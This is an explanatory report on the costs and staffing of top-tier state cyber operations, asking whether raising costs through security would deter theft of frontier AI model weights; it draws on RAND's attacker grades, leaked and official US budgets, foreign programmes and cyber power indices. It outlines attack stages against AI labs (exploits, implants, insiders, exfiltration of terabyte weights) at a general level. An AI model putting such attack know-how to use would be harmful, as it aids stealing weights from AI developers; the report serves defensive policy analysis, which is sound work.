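# What top-tier state cyber operations cost, and whether higher costs would deter the theft of frontier AI weights

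## What does a top-tier state cyber operation consist of?

A state cyber operation is an attempt by a government, or people working for one, to break into someone else's computers. The attackers may want to copy information without the owner noticing, or to damage the machines and whatever they control. Intelligence agencies and military units run these operations, sometimes with private contractors. The strongest programmes combine hacking with older espionage methods, such as recruiting agents and planting hidden devices.

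A state might want to copy the model weights of a frontier AI system, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) compares reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to run a model of that kind. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights themselves may reveal.

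Frontier AI weights would be very valuable to a state. The cost of stealing them depends a good deal on which expenses one counts.

### The parts and the stages

Hackers depend on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let an outsider break its security. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know of or has not yet fixed, so users have no update to install. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability. Modern devices have several layers of protection, so gaining full control of one may take an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence. Once inside, the attacker may leave an implant, which is hidden software or hardware that keeps the access open. Some operations also need close access, meaning a person or device physically near the target. Nevo and colleagues mention one such tool, a USB cable on sale for $180 that can give its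 owner full remote control of a device.

Many intrusions involve no zero-day. Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, including stolen passwords, unpatched software, forgotten copies of the data, compromised suppliers, bribery and, at the extreme, military takeover of the building. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models, notes that a real campaign will typically combine several techniques, one after another or at the same time.

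It helps to follow a campaign through by asking what each stage uses up.

An operation begins with studying the target, which takes mostly staff time. Analysts need to learn who has access to the weights, which suppliers serve the company, what software it runs and where the weights are stored. A criminal group will usually give up on a hard target and try an easier one, but a state can assign a dedicated team to a high-priority target for as long as it takes. It can also use communications it already intercepts.

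An operation may gain entry through an exploit, a stolen password, a compromised supplier or an agent inside the target organization. It also needs infrastructure, such as servers and accounts that do not lead back to the state. The state can spread the cost of an exploit across many targets until somebody notices it, while an agent may take years to place and is useful against one employer.

The work after entry is slow and requires skilled people. The first machine an intruder reaches seldom holds the weights, so operators have to gather more credentials, plant implants and move towards the systems that do, all without being detected. Nevo and colleagues note that most state-grade hacking groups remain in place for years before anyone discovers them.

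Copying the weights out has few parallels in ordinary espionage because the file is so large. Frontier weights reach terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a few documents. A defender can make it harder still with hardware that caps how fast data can leave, which forces the attacker to take longer. If the network has no outside connection, the attacker probably needs close access, which shifts spending from programmers to agents and couriers.

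The largest teams are big because the work is so varied. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes organisations of more than 1,000 people, including hackers, social engineers (specialists in deceiving staff), saboteurs, surveillance experts, logistics specialists and human intelligence agents. These organisations can pursue one target on several fronts for years, so they do not have to guess in advance which route will work.

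The cost of an operation depends on which of these things the state can use again. Staff hours are used up, but the state can reuse the exploits, servers and training unless the operation is exposed.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Nevo and colleagues defined five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to compare attackers. Each grade describes an operation's people, time and money, and what the attackers already have when they begin.

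| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools and servers; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
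| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, across hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
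| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades; state resources as in OC4 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The grades describe operations rather than countries. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a company could withstand a particular state therefore depends on how badly that state wants what the company has. A model ranked two-hundredth on an agency's target list faces OC4 at worst, but if it were near the top it would face an OC5 operation, with ten times the people and up to a hundred times the money.

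The budget column covers spending on the specific operation only. At OC4 it allows $100,000 per person for a year's work, which in a rich country would not go far beyond salaries. The servers, the interception stations and much of the stock of exploits must therefore be funded from outside this budget, and the definition lists infrastructure separately. A hundred OC4 operations at the full $10 million would cost $1 billion a year, which is the ceiling for a single OC5 operation. Because these figures are ceilings, an operation can belong in the top grade without spending $1 billion.

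Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, aims to stop the attacker grade of the same number. A system at SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that the RAND team and its experts think it requires. The SL2 benchmark, for instance, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and the SL4 benchmark adds the hardware limits on outgoing data. The claim for SL5 is weaker, namely that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no one could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

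### How solid the scale is

The grades rest on expert judgment, not on the accounts of real operations. Nevo and colleagues developed them in consultation with experts, and interviewed 32 people for the study as a whole: national security officials, security specialists from industry, current and former staff of AI companies, and two experts on insider threats. The grades are meant as thresholds along a continuum, and each grade's title is only an intuitive example, with the definition beneath it taking precedence. Each grade after the second has exactly ten times as many people as the one before, and every budget is a power of ten. The figures are therefore orders of magnitude, and $1 billion does not rule out $400 million or $2 billion.

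The scale is also weakest at OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter most for a state's theft of weights, because the experts agreed much less about what those attackers can do than about OC1 to OC3. RAND's feasibility scores do not show this difference, because each score is a rough average of the experts' opinions. Those opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but diverged on physical intrusion, supply chains, human agents and whether an attacker has zero-days available at scale, which are the resources that set states apart from criminals.

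Many of the national security experts told the RAND team that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues conclude that an estimate based only on detected operations would be too low, which seems right. But secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to check whether an estimate is too high.

The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged, so it shows that the scale has become common vocabulary at RAND but adds no new measurement of its upper end. Among the study's 20 experts, some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. This is probably partly because the intelligence people know what states do, and partly because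 people tend to plan for the threats their own profession deals with.

### Total cost and marginal cost

Nevo and colleagues warn against pricing an attack by adding up everything it requires. Their example is a claim that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That may be close to the true cost of the attack for a criminal who starts from nothing. But a state with a standing programme builds such tools routinely and uses them many times, so its marginal cost (the cost of one more operation once the staff, tools and access exist) is much lower than the total.

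A simple formula keeps the two apart. Let F be the yearly cost of the standing programme, and n the number of operations that share it in a year. Let D be direct spending on the operation in question, q the chance that the target or somebody else exposes it, and L the loss to the state if that happens, mostly in tools and access that it can no longer use. Then

full cost = F/n + D + qL

marginal cost = D + qL

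The full cost of an operation can be well above its marginal cost. Suppose, for illustration, F is $500 million, n is 200, D is $1 million, q is 0.2 and L is $10 million. The operation's share of the programme is $500 million divided by 200, or $2.5 million, and the expected loss from exposure is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. The full cost is therefore $5.5 million, and the marginal cost, which excludes the programme share, is $3 million.

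Which figure to use depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to build a hacking programme should look at full cost, which is $53 million per operation if it expects to run only ten a year on the same $500 million. A government that already has a programme pays F whether or not it goes after one more target, so only the $3 million matters for that choice. All the states that could mount an OC5 operation already have programmes.

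Better security at an AI company can raise D, the direct spending, by forcing the attacker to spend more time and use better tools. It can also raise q, the chance of exposure, by making detection more likely. It has almost no effect on F. In the invented example, doubling q to 0.4 adds $2 million to the cost of the operation, and multiplying D by ten adds $9 million.

The formula gives the cost of an attempt, but a state presumably cares about the cost of a success. If each attempt in the example had an independent one-in-four chance of working, the state would need four attempts on average, at an expected marginal cost of $12 million. Staff are also limited. When every good team is busy, a new operation displaces another, and D should include the value of what the state gives up.

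At OC5, however, the gap between full and marginal cost may largely close. If an operation needs $300 million of research and agents that are useless against any other target, that money belongs in D, and the programme's $2.5 million share is small by comparison. RAND's warning therefore applies most to the standard operations that a state runs by the hundred. For OC5, the important unknown is how much of the $1 billion pays for work specific to one target rather than tools the state will use again.

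In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argues that one has to weigh an operation's value together with its cost to both sides, and that the skill of the organisations involved does much to decide who has the advantage. Her case study is Stuxnet, the malicious software used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. A policy brief based on her article, from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that Stuxnet likely cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. This suggests that attack is not always cheap, but the case applies imperfectly to model weights. Slayton also finds that the attacker's advantage is smaller against physical machinery than against an information network, and stealing weights means copying a file.

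## How much do the leading states spend, and how many people do they employ?

Governments keep the standing cost of their hacking programmes, F in the formula above, secret. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, gave the Washington Post that year's classified US intelligence budget. This is the only detailed public record, and it is still the best guide to how the money is divided, because the totals that the US government publishes combine hacking with satellites, analysis and the defence of its own networks.

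### The American budget that leaked in 2013

The Independent reported that the budget was $52.6 billion for 16 agencies with 107,035 employees. The largest shares, which TheBlaze (2013) relayed from the Post, were $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. Pew Research Center broke down the same budget by purpose, with $25.3 billion for collecting information and more than $14 billion for management, facilities and support. The administration proposed these amounts to Congress, and actual spending may have differed.

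Hacking took a small part of the US intelligence budget. Gellman and Nakashima (2013) reported in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* that the budget for cyber operations was $1.02 billion, about a third of which paid for defending military and other classified networks. Most of the rest appears to have gone to GENIE, a $651.7 million programme for breaking into foreign networks and keeping control of them. GENIE's budget was about 1.2 percent of the intelligence budget and equal to 6 percent of the NSA's.

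GENIE relied on large numbers of implants, written by an NSA unit called Tailored Access Operations. The unit preferred to target networks rather than individual computers, because one router or firewall can give access to hundreds or thousands of other devices. The programme had 21,252 implants in 2008 and 68,975 in 2011, and expected to have at least 85,000 by the end of 2013. Dividing the 2013 budget by 85,000 gives about $7,700 per implant per year. This average includes many implants that nobody was actively using, so it is a poor guide to the cost of getting into a well-defended machine. It does show that a large programme can spread its fixed costs over many implants.

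The staff numbered 1,870, so the budget was about $350,000 per person. RAND's definition of an OC4 operation allows $100,000 per person. The difference is presumably spending on servers, tools and access, which RAND counts separately.

The NSA also set aside $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" from private vendors. That is under 4 percent of what GENIE spent, and it is not the full cost of the agency's exploits. The NSA designed most of its implants itself, and the salaries of any staff who looked for vulnerabilities would fall under other budget lines.

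The best-known number in the leak is the 231 offensive operations that US intelligence services carried out in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets. But stealing model weights would probably not have counted as one. A presidential directive of October 2012 defined offensive operations as those meant to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy data or computers. Officials called breaking in to copy something "exploitation", and most of GENIE's work was of this kind. If the budget used the same definition, the 231 counts only sabotage and disruption, and doesn't show how many thefts the US could attempt in a year.

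GENIE was only part of the American effort. The CIA's Information Operations Center employed hundreds of people and had become one of the agency's largest divisions. Some operations relied on CIA operatives or clandestine military forces to plant hardware by hand, and their pay probably came from other parts of the budget. For an operation against a single well-guarded company, this other spending might matter more than GENIE's.

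The agencies wrote the document in secret to justify a budget request. The dollar figures are probably accurate, since overseers could check them, but the descriptions of performance deserve more caution. In 2011 GENIE made full use of only 8,448 of its 68,975 implanted machines because it lacked people to operate them, and the NSA was bringing in an automated system called TURBINE to manage "potentially millions of implants". An agency that wants money for automation has a reason to stress how stretched its staff are.

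The leak also allows a rough check on the attacker grades of Nevo and colleagues at RAND. A hundred OC4 operations a year, each at the grade's cost ceiling, would cost $1 billion. That is more than GENIE's entire budget, even after adding some 40 percent for inflation since 2013. Either the typical state operation costs well below the ceiling, or budgets have grown a good deal since then. At the top grade, OC5, staff is a tighter limit than money. One operation uses 1,000 people, more than half of GENIE's staff, though some would be agents and surveillance specialists from other services. This fits RAND's view that such operations are rare.

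### What the United States spends now

The United States funds intelligence through two programs. The National Intelligence Program, whose budget Snowden leaked, pays for the CIA, the NSA and the other agencies that serve national policymakers. Congress gave it $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Military Intelligence Program supports tactical military operations and received $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The two programs total $109 billion, up from $101.1 billion the year before, a figure given in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. This total excludes some intelligence work that other departments do for their own purposes.

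The administration has asked for more intelligence funding for fiscal 2027, and nearly all of the increase is military. The national request is $81.9 billion, the same as the year before, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requested $50.0 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, 62 percent more than Congress gave for 2026. Neither office publishes a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase would pay for hacking.

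As a crude estimate from the leak, GENIE would now have about $970 million a year if it still took 1.2 percent of the national programme. The true figure could be much higher, because the military has built most of its cyber forces since 2013 and officials have described cyber operations as a rising priority over that time. But break-ins are unlikely to take more than a few percent of the $109 billion.

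The Pentagon, which publishes a separate cyber budget, plans to spend nearly $20.5 billion on "cyberspace activities" in fiscal 2027, up from about $15.1 billion, MeriTalk reported. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* lists three portfolios in this category, which are cybersecurity, cyberspace operations, and research and development. The cybersecurity money goes largely to protecting the department's own systems, and only part of the operations money pays for attack. The total also includes classified programmes whose size is not public.

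Cyber Command, the military headquarters for these operations, controls a smaller sum. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), presented to the Senate by the head of both the command and the NSA, puts it at nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget. That money covers three missions: defending the country against hostile hackers, running and protecting the military's networks, and supporting commanders in the field with operations of every kind. The $4 billion is therefore an upper limit on what the command controls for offence, and the true figure is probably well below it. The NSA's own hacking is funded mostly from the intelligence budget, so the command's money is not the American total.

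Congress has set aside at least one sum specifically for offensive cyber operations. The budget law of July 2025 provided $1 billion for them as part of a package for the Indo-Pacific. The Pentagon may spend the money until September 2029, which is about $250 million a year if spread evenly. Cyber Command has also asked for $138 million in fiscal 2027 for artificial intelligence in cyber operations, up from $5 million, according to Jamison (2026), in *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations*. That request covers both defence and attack.

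Counts of operations have become less informative over time. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) gives a figure about 35 times the 231 operations counted for 2011, but the two numbers cannot show a trend. The 8,000 missions apparently include defensive ones, and one military command carried them out, whereas the intelligence services carried out the 231.

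The Pentagon planned its Cyber Mission Force in 2012 as 133 teams with about 6,200 members, and has added teams since. Rudd told the Senate that the present force meets its readiness standards but is "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". A commander asking for resources has reason to say this, though he was also describing his own organisation's shortcomings. Some lawmakers want to go further and create a separate military service for cyber operations. Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reported that two Washington think tanks estimated this would cost $10 billion and take a year or more. That estimate covers setting up a whole service, including its administration, so it is a poor guide to what hacking costs.

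### China, Russia and the smaller programmes

The evidence for other countries is much thinner, and a good deal of it comes from American officials, who have reasons to present their opponents as formidable.

China's hackers work mainly for the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and for the army, which made its cyber troops a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024. Neither publishes a budget or a headcount for hacking. The most quoted claim about numbers came from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who told a congressional hearing on the bureau's budget in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber its cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if all of them worked only on China. He did not say whom he was counting, but if the FBI had about 3,500 such staff, the ratio would mean at least 175,000 Chinese hackers.

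Officials who testified in 2026 were more guarded about numbers. Rudd said that China has built "a substantial cyberspace operations force", with support from its defence, cybersecurity and technology industries. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, called China the most significant cyber challenge to the United States and said that it invests heavily in its cyber workforce, but gave no budget or headcount. Any total for China is hard to interpret because employees of private firms may work for the state on one contract and for a commercial client on the next.

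Russia divides its cyber operations among military intelligence (the GRU), the domestic security service (the FSB) and the foreign intelligence service (the SVR). Court cases occasionally indicate the size of a team. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party during the 2016 election. Prosecutors can charge only the people they identify, so 12 is a minimum for that campaign. Even so, the case suggests that a fairly small group can do a lot of damage to a poorly defended target.

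Russia also gets help that doesn't appear in any budget. According to Rudd, the Kremlin encourages, or at least tolerates, criminal hackers who indirectly serve its purposes abroad. They cost the state little, but a criminal gang would be of limited use in a patient operation against one company. Sutton added that Russia's cyber efforts are heavily focused on the war in Ukraine. Reassigning a good team from the war to target an AI company would add to D, the direct cost.

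Britain has told the public more. In 2020 the government announced the National Cyber Force, which joins staff from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Press reports at the time said it had several hundred people and planned to reach about 3,000 within a decade. Numbers like these come from official briefings at the launch of a new organisation, when ministers want it to look large, and the plan doesn't show how many of the posts have been filled.

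Israel's best-known hackers belong to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Press estimates of its size usually range from 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers. Its hackers must be a fraction of that, because the unit also intercepts, translates and analyses communications. Many of its members are conscripts who leave after a few years. Veterans who found security companies benefit commercially from the unit's reputation, so they have little reason to play it down.

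Unlike the other leading states, North Korea makes money from its hacking. Sutton, citing the blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis, told Congress that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and more than $6 billion over the years. The state can also earn wages by placing its IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, which may give it insider access. Chainalysis sells tracing services, so it benefits from public concern about theft. Other researchers can see the transfers on the blockchain and check at least the amounts, but it is harder to determine who was behind them.

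These takings may make a tight state budget less of a limit on North Korea than on another poor country, though they aren't direct evidence of what the programme costs. If stolen money already covers the wages of its hackers, the relevant cost of sending a team after model weights is the cryptocurrency the team would otherwise have stolen, which could be a large sum for a good team.

### Official figures, leaks and guesses

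The table sorts the main figures by reliability. Official totals are usually accurate but too broad. The leaked figures are the most specific, but they are more than ten years old.

| Kind | Figure | Source and date | What it covers | Likely bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | $78.1 billion | US National Intelligence Program, fiscal 2026 (ExecutiveGov) | All national intelligence, from satellites to analysts | Reliable total without a breakdown |
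| Official | $30.9 billion | US Military Intelligence Program, fiscal 2026 (ExecutiveGov) | Intelligence in support of military operations | As above |
| Official | $20.5 billion | Pentagon plan for fiscal 2027 (MeriTalk) | Cybersecurity, operations and research | A request; includes the defence of its own networks |
| Official | Nearly $4 billion | Cyber Command, April 2026 (Rudd) | Defence and attack together | Omits the NSA's own hacking |
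| Official | $1 billion | US budget law, July 2025 | Offensive cyber operations, to 2029 | One addition to a secret base |
| Leak | $652 million; 1,870 staff | US budget for 2013 (Gellman and Nakashima) | GENIE, the NSA's break-in programme | Old; a request to Congress |
| Leak | $25.1 million | Same | Vulnerabilities bought from vendors | Omits those the agency found itself |
| Private estimate | Over $2 billion stolen in 2025 | Chainalysis, through Sutton | North Korean theft of cryptocurrency | Measures income, not spending |
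| Official claim | At least 50 Chinese hackers to each FBI cyber employee | FBI director, 2023 | Undefined | Part of a case for a larger budget |
| Press estimate | About 3,000 (planned) | British press, 2020 | National Cyber Force | A target, from official briefings |
| Press estimate | 5,000 to 10,000 | Israeli and foreign press | Unit 8200, including non-hackers | No official count to check against |

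### Whom the headcounts count

The figure of 175,000 Chinese hackers is about 94 times the staff of GENIE and 28 times the planned size of the Cyber Mission Force. China may well have far more hackers than the United States, but a gap of that size more likely means that the counts cover different things. The broadest possible American count could start from the 107,035 people who worked in the intelligence agencies in 2013, though not all of them were hackers.

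Only a minority of the people in the Cyber Mission Force can move through a hostile network undetected. Of its original 133 teams, 68 defended military networks and 25 provided analysis and planning support. The other 40, with perhaps 2,500 people, worked against foreign opponents, but they also included linguists, intelligence analysts and planners. Other countries' totals presumably include many people in similar supporting and defensive roles.

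In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military cyber forces, divides what a state needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and gives most weight to the people. A government can buy exploits and rent servers within months, but it takes years to train operators who can use them without getting caught. The organisation must also keep those operators long enough for them to gain experience.

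American officials describe this difficulty. Sutton told Congress that the Pentagon has had trouble recruiting people with the right aptitude, giving them sufficiently specialised training, and keeping its best operators when private companies offer them more. The GENIE figures also suggest that operators' attention was scarcer than access. In 2011 the programme could get into about eight machines for every one its operators fully exploited.

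Exploit developers are probably even scarcer. Finding a new flaw in a well-tested product takes a particular talent, and ten average engineers may not be able to replace one very good one. But a state needs fewer of them, because many teams can use the same exploit until someone discovers it. A large headcount is therefore weak evidence that a state has the few dozen or few hundred specialists a difficult target would require.

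An extra $10 million is trivial beside any of the budgets above, but a state may struggle to spare a first-rate team for a year. If so, money is a less useful measure of how hard model weights are to steal than it first appears, and defences that use up the time of an attacker's skilled staff would hinder the attacker more than the added dollar cost suggests.

Automation could weaken that constraint. Sutton expects AI to take over lower-risk tasks and free skilled operators for specialised work, and she cited a February 2026 report from Google that hackers were already using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. TURBINE was an earlier attempt at this kind of automation. If these tools take over much of the work of trained operators, headcounts will be even less informative, and a state with few experts could run operations that only the largest programmes can staff today.

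## What do rankings of national cyber power measure?

Because budgets and headcounts give an incomplete picture, rankings of national cyber power combine many kinds of evidence. The two best known come from Harvard's Belfer Center, which scores 30 states with a formula, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank whose researchers sort states into three tiers by judgment. Both put the United States first but differ on several other states, especially Israel and Iran, mostly because they count different things.

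### The Belfer index

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy 2022), apparently the latest edition, defines cyber power as a state's effective use of cyber capabilities to achieve its national objectives. It lists eight: watching domestic groups, defending the country's networks, controlling information, collecting foreign intelligence, building up the technology industry, disabling an adversary's infrastructure, shaping international rules and standards, and amassing wealth.

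For each objective, they score a state's capability and its intent. Capability comes from 29 public indicators. Some have an obvious connection to hacking, such as the number of staff in military cyber units or the number of attacks that outsiders have publicly attributed to the state. Others are more distant, such as patent applications, the share of internet users on social media, and successful requests to Google to take down content. To put the indicators on one scale, the team gives the lowest state 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest in between:

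normalised value = 100 × (state's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The team then averages the indicators that bear on an objective, of which there are eight for foreign intelligence and seven for disabling infrastructure.

Intent is a number between 0 and 1. For foreign intelligence and for disabling infrastructure, it depends on five yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the state's military strategy, its military cyber unit and its intelligence agency acknowledge having the capability. The fourth asks whether the objective appears in more than one national strategy, and the fifth whether anyone has attributed at least one such attack to the state. The scores then combine as follows:

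score for one objective = average capability × intent

total score = the sum of the eight objective scores

Intent therefore works as a weight on capability. Voo and colleagues assume that a state will invest in and deploy a capability only if it shows fairly strong intent to do so. This assumption is reasonable for technical standards or public awareness campaigns, which governments have no reason to hide, but it works badly for espionage. If the five questions counted equally, a state with a capability of 60 that admits nothing but has been caught once would get an intent of 0.2 and a score of 12. A state with a capability of only 40 but a yes on all five questions would score 40.

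The published results show the same effect. Britain ranks 16th in capability to disable infrastructure, behind Brazil and Malaysia, but first in intent, which lifts it to fourth overall on that objective. Spain ranks first in intent to collect foreign intelligence, and China ranks 15th. The charts show only the order, so neighbouring states may be tied, but it is hard to believe that China is less intent on foreign espionage than Spain.

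### The IISS tiers

IISS researchers spent two years assessing 15 countries in prose. C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower?* (2021) lists their seven categories: strategy and doctrine; command and control; core cyber-intelligence capability; "cyber empowerment and dependence", which is largely about the digital economy; security and resilience; global leadership; and offensive capability. Tier One states have world-leading strengths in every category, and Tier Two states have them in some. Tier Three states have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but significant weaknesses in others, according to the definition quoted on CommBox's page on *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*.

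IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* assigns countries to tiers based on its researchers' judgment. Its chapter on Britain rates the country's cyber intelligence highly because of its record of detecting attacks and disrupting terrorists, and because of "many hints" in the Snowden leaks about its sophistication and reach. The chapter also notes that Britain is short of skilled staff and cannot spend on the scale of the United States or China. This method can take account of secret capabilities that have partly come to light, but no formula connects the evidence to the tier, so a reader cannot recompute the result. OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* criticises the study for not stating its assumptions openly.

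Both institutions have published newer work, but none of it replaces these rankings. A second IISS volume assessed ten more states, bringing the total to 25, with the United States still alone in Tier One, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. IISS also released a test version of its Cyber Power Matrix in 2024, with a full launch planned for 2025. One of its researchers, interviewed for Naicker's *Redefining state influence in cyberspace* (2024), described it as an interactive platform for tracking what states have done since 2001. The Belfer Center's *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025) grades the published strategies of seven countries on 70 criteria. It does not measure offence, and it covers only two of the states in the table below, the United States and Britain.

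### Where the leading states stand

| State | Belfer 2022, overall (of 30) | Belfer, foreign intelligence | Belfer, disabling infrastructure | IISS tier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | One |
| China | 2 | 2 | 3 | Two |
| Russia | 3 | 10 | 2 | Two |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | 4 | Two |
| Iran | 10 | 18 | 5 | Three |
| North Korea | 14 | 25 | 6 | Three |
| Israel | 19 | 6 | 9 | Two |

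Israel is in the same IISS tier as China and Russia, but the Belfer index by Voo and colleagues ranks it below Iran and North Korea, which IISS puts a tier lower. Iran's position in the Belfer index is also unstable. It rose from 22nd in 2020 to 10th in 2022, partly because the team scored the wealth objective for the first time. The team measured capability on that objective by counting financially motivated attacks, and only North Korea, China, Vietnam and Iran registered any score.

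IISS placed Iran in the bottom tier partly because of its weak defences, which make a state easier to spy on but do not stop it from attacking others. Israel Hayom's *Israel ranks among strongest global cyber powers* (2021) quotes the study as calling Iran "a determined cyber actor" that would struggle to improve its own defences because of economic and political hardship.

The gap between the United States and China has a similar explanation. The Financial Times reported the IISS study under a headline that put China at least a decade behind. Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, warned Western governments against taking comfort from this, since China's leaders are following a long-term strategy. According to TRT World, Greg Austin, one of the study's authors, said the gap rests mainly on the two countries' digital economies. Infosecurity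 Magazine's *US the Only Top Tier Cyber-power* reports that the study also found China's own security poor and its intelligence analysis weak. These findings don't indicate that Chinese hackers are ten years behind American ones at breaking into a company.

### How Israel came 19th

Israel shows how much the Belfer ranking depends on the choice of objectives. The table gives Israel's rank among the 30 states on each objective.

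| Objective | Capability | Intent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Disabling infrastructure | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Technology industry | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| National defence | 7 | 25 | 19 |
| Domestic surveillance | 10 | 23 | 19 |
| Rules and standards | 12 | 27 | 21 or 22 |
| Information control | 20 | 29 | 24 or 25 |
| Amassing wealth | No score | Not applicable | No score |

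Israel ranks sixth in foreign intelligence because its capability and intent are both fairly high. On national defence, it has the seventh-best capability, but low intent pulls it down to 19th. The five intent questions for defence include whether the government has published a protection plan, runs public awareness campaigns and has kept defence as an objective across several strategies. A government that publishes little will therefore lose points even if it defends itself well. The overall score adds up all eight objectives, so Israel's foreign intelligence result has the same weight as its poor result in technical standards.

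Someone interested in hacking might count only two objectives, foreign intelligence and disabling infrastructure. The charts show the order of countries on each objective but not their exact scores. From that order, Israel could come anywhere from fifth to tenth, depending on how much weight each objective got. The United States, China, Britain and the Netherlands rank above it on both objectives, and Australia, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Vietnam rank above it on one. Israel would therefore climb at least nine places without any change in the data.

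Dropping intent would also change Israel's rank, sometimes for the worse. On capability alone, it would fall from 9th to 23rd at disabling infrastructure, below Italy and Ukraine. Israel Hayom described the Stuxnet attack on Iran as the work of the United States and Israel. The index probably misses much about offensive skill if it puts one of the states behind Stuxnet 23rd.

### Why the rankings say little about top-tier offence

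The most serious problem is secrecy. Voo and colleagues acknowledge that a state which deliberately hides its capabilities will rank too low, and name China, Israel, Iran and North Korea as likely cases. When data were missing, they estimated a value from states of similar population, wealth or geography, or from related indicators. They did this for North Korea on every indicator that had gaps, including the size of its military cyber force. Such estimates are unlikely to be right for a country that has put unusual effort into hacking for its size.

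The indicators that come closest to measuring offence are counts of attacks attributed to each state. These counts can mislead because they depend both on how many operations a state runs and on how often others notice them and identify who was responsible. Suppose one state runs 100 operations and outsiders correctly attribute 30 percent of them, while another runs 300 and outsiders attribute 5 percent. The first will have 30 attacks on its record and the second only 15, so the second will look weaker because it hides better.

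This probably happens in practice. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* notes that the most capable states invest heavily in avoiding detection and attribution. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, but its point is consistent with what RAND's interviewees said about attacks that never become public. Voo and colleagues attribute Russia's move past Britain in 2022 largely to the greater number of Russian operations that became publicly known. They caution that a change in rank does not show that a state's absolute power has risen or fallen.

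The counts also don't reflect quality. Experts at the team's workshops noted that the 2020 edition gave a low-level attack the same score as a highly sophisticated one. The team accepted this and concluded that public data cannot measure technical complexity. In 2022 it added a second database, which covers incidents that cost more than $1 million, but attackers can cause large losses without much skill. For example, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) can do great damage through an old vulnerability.

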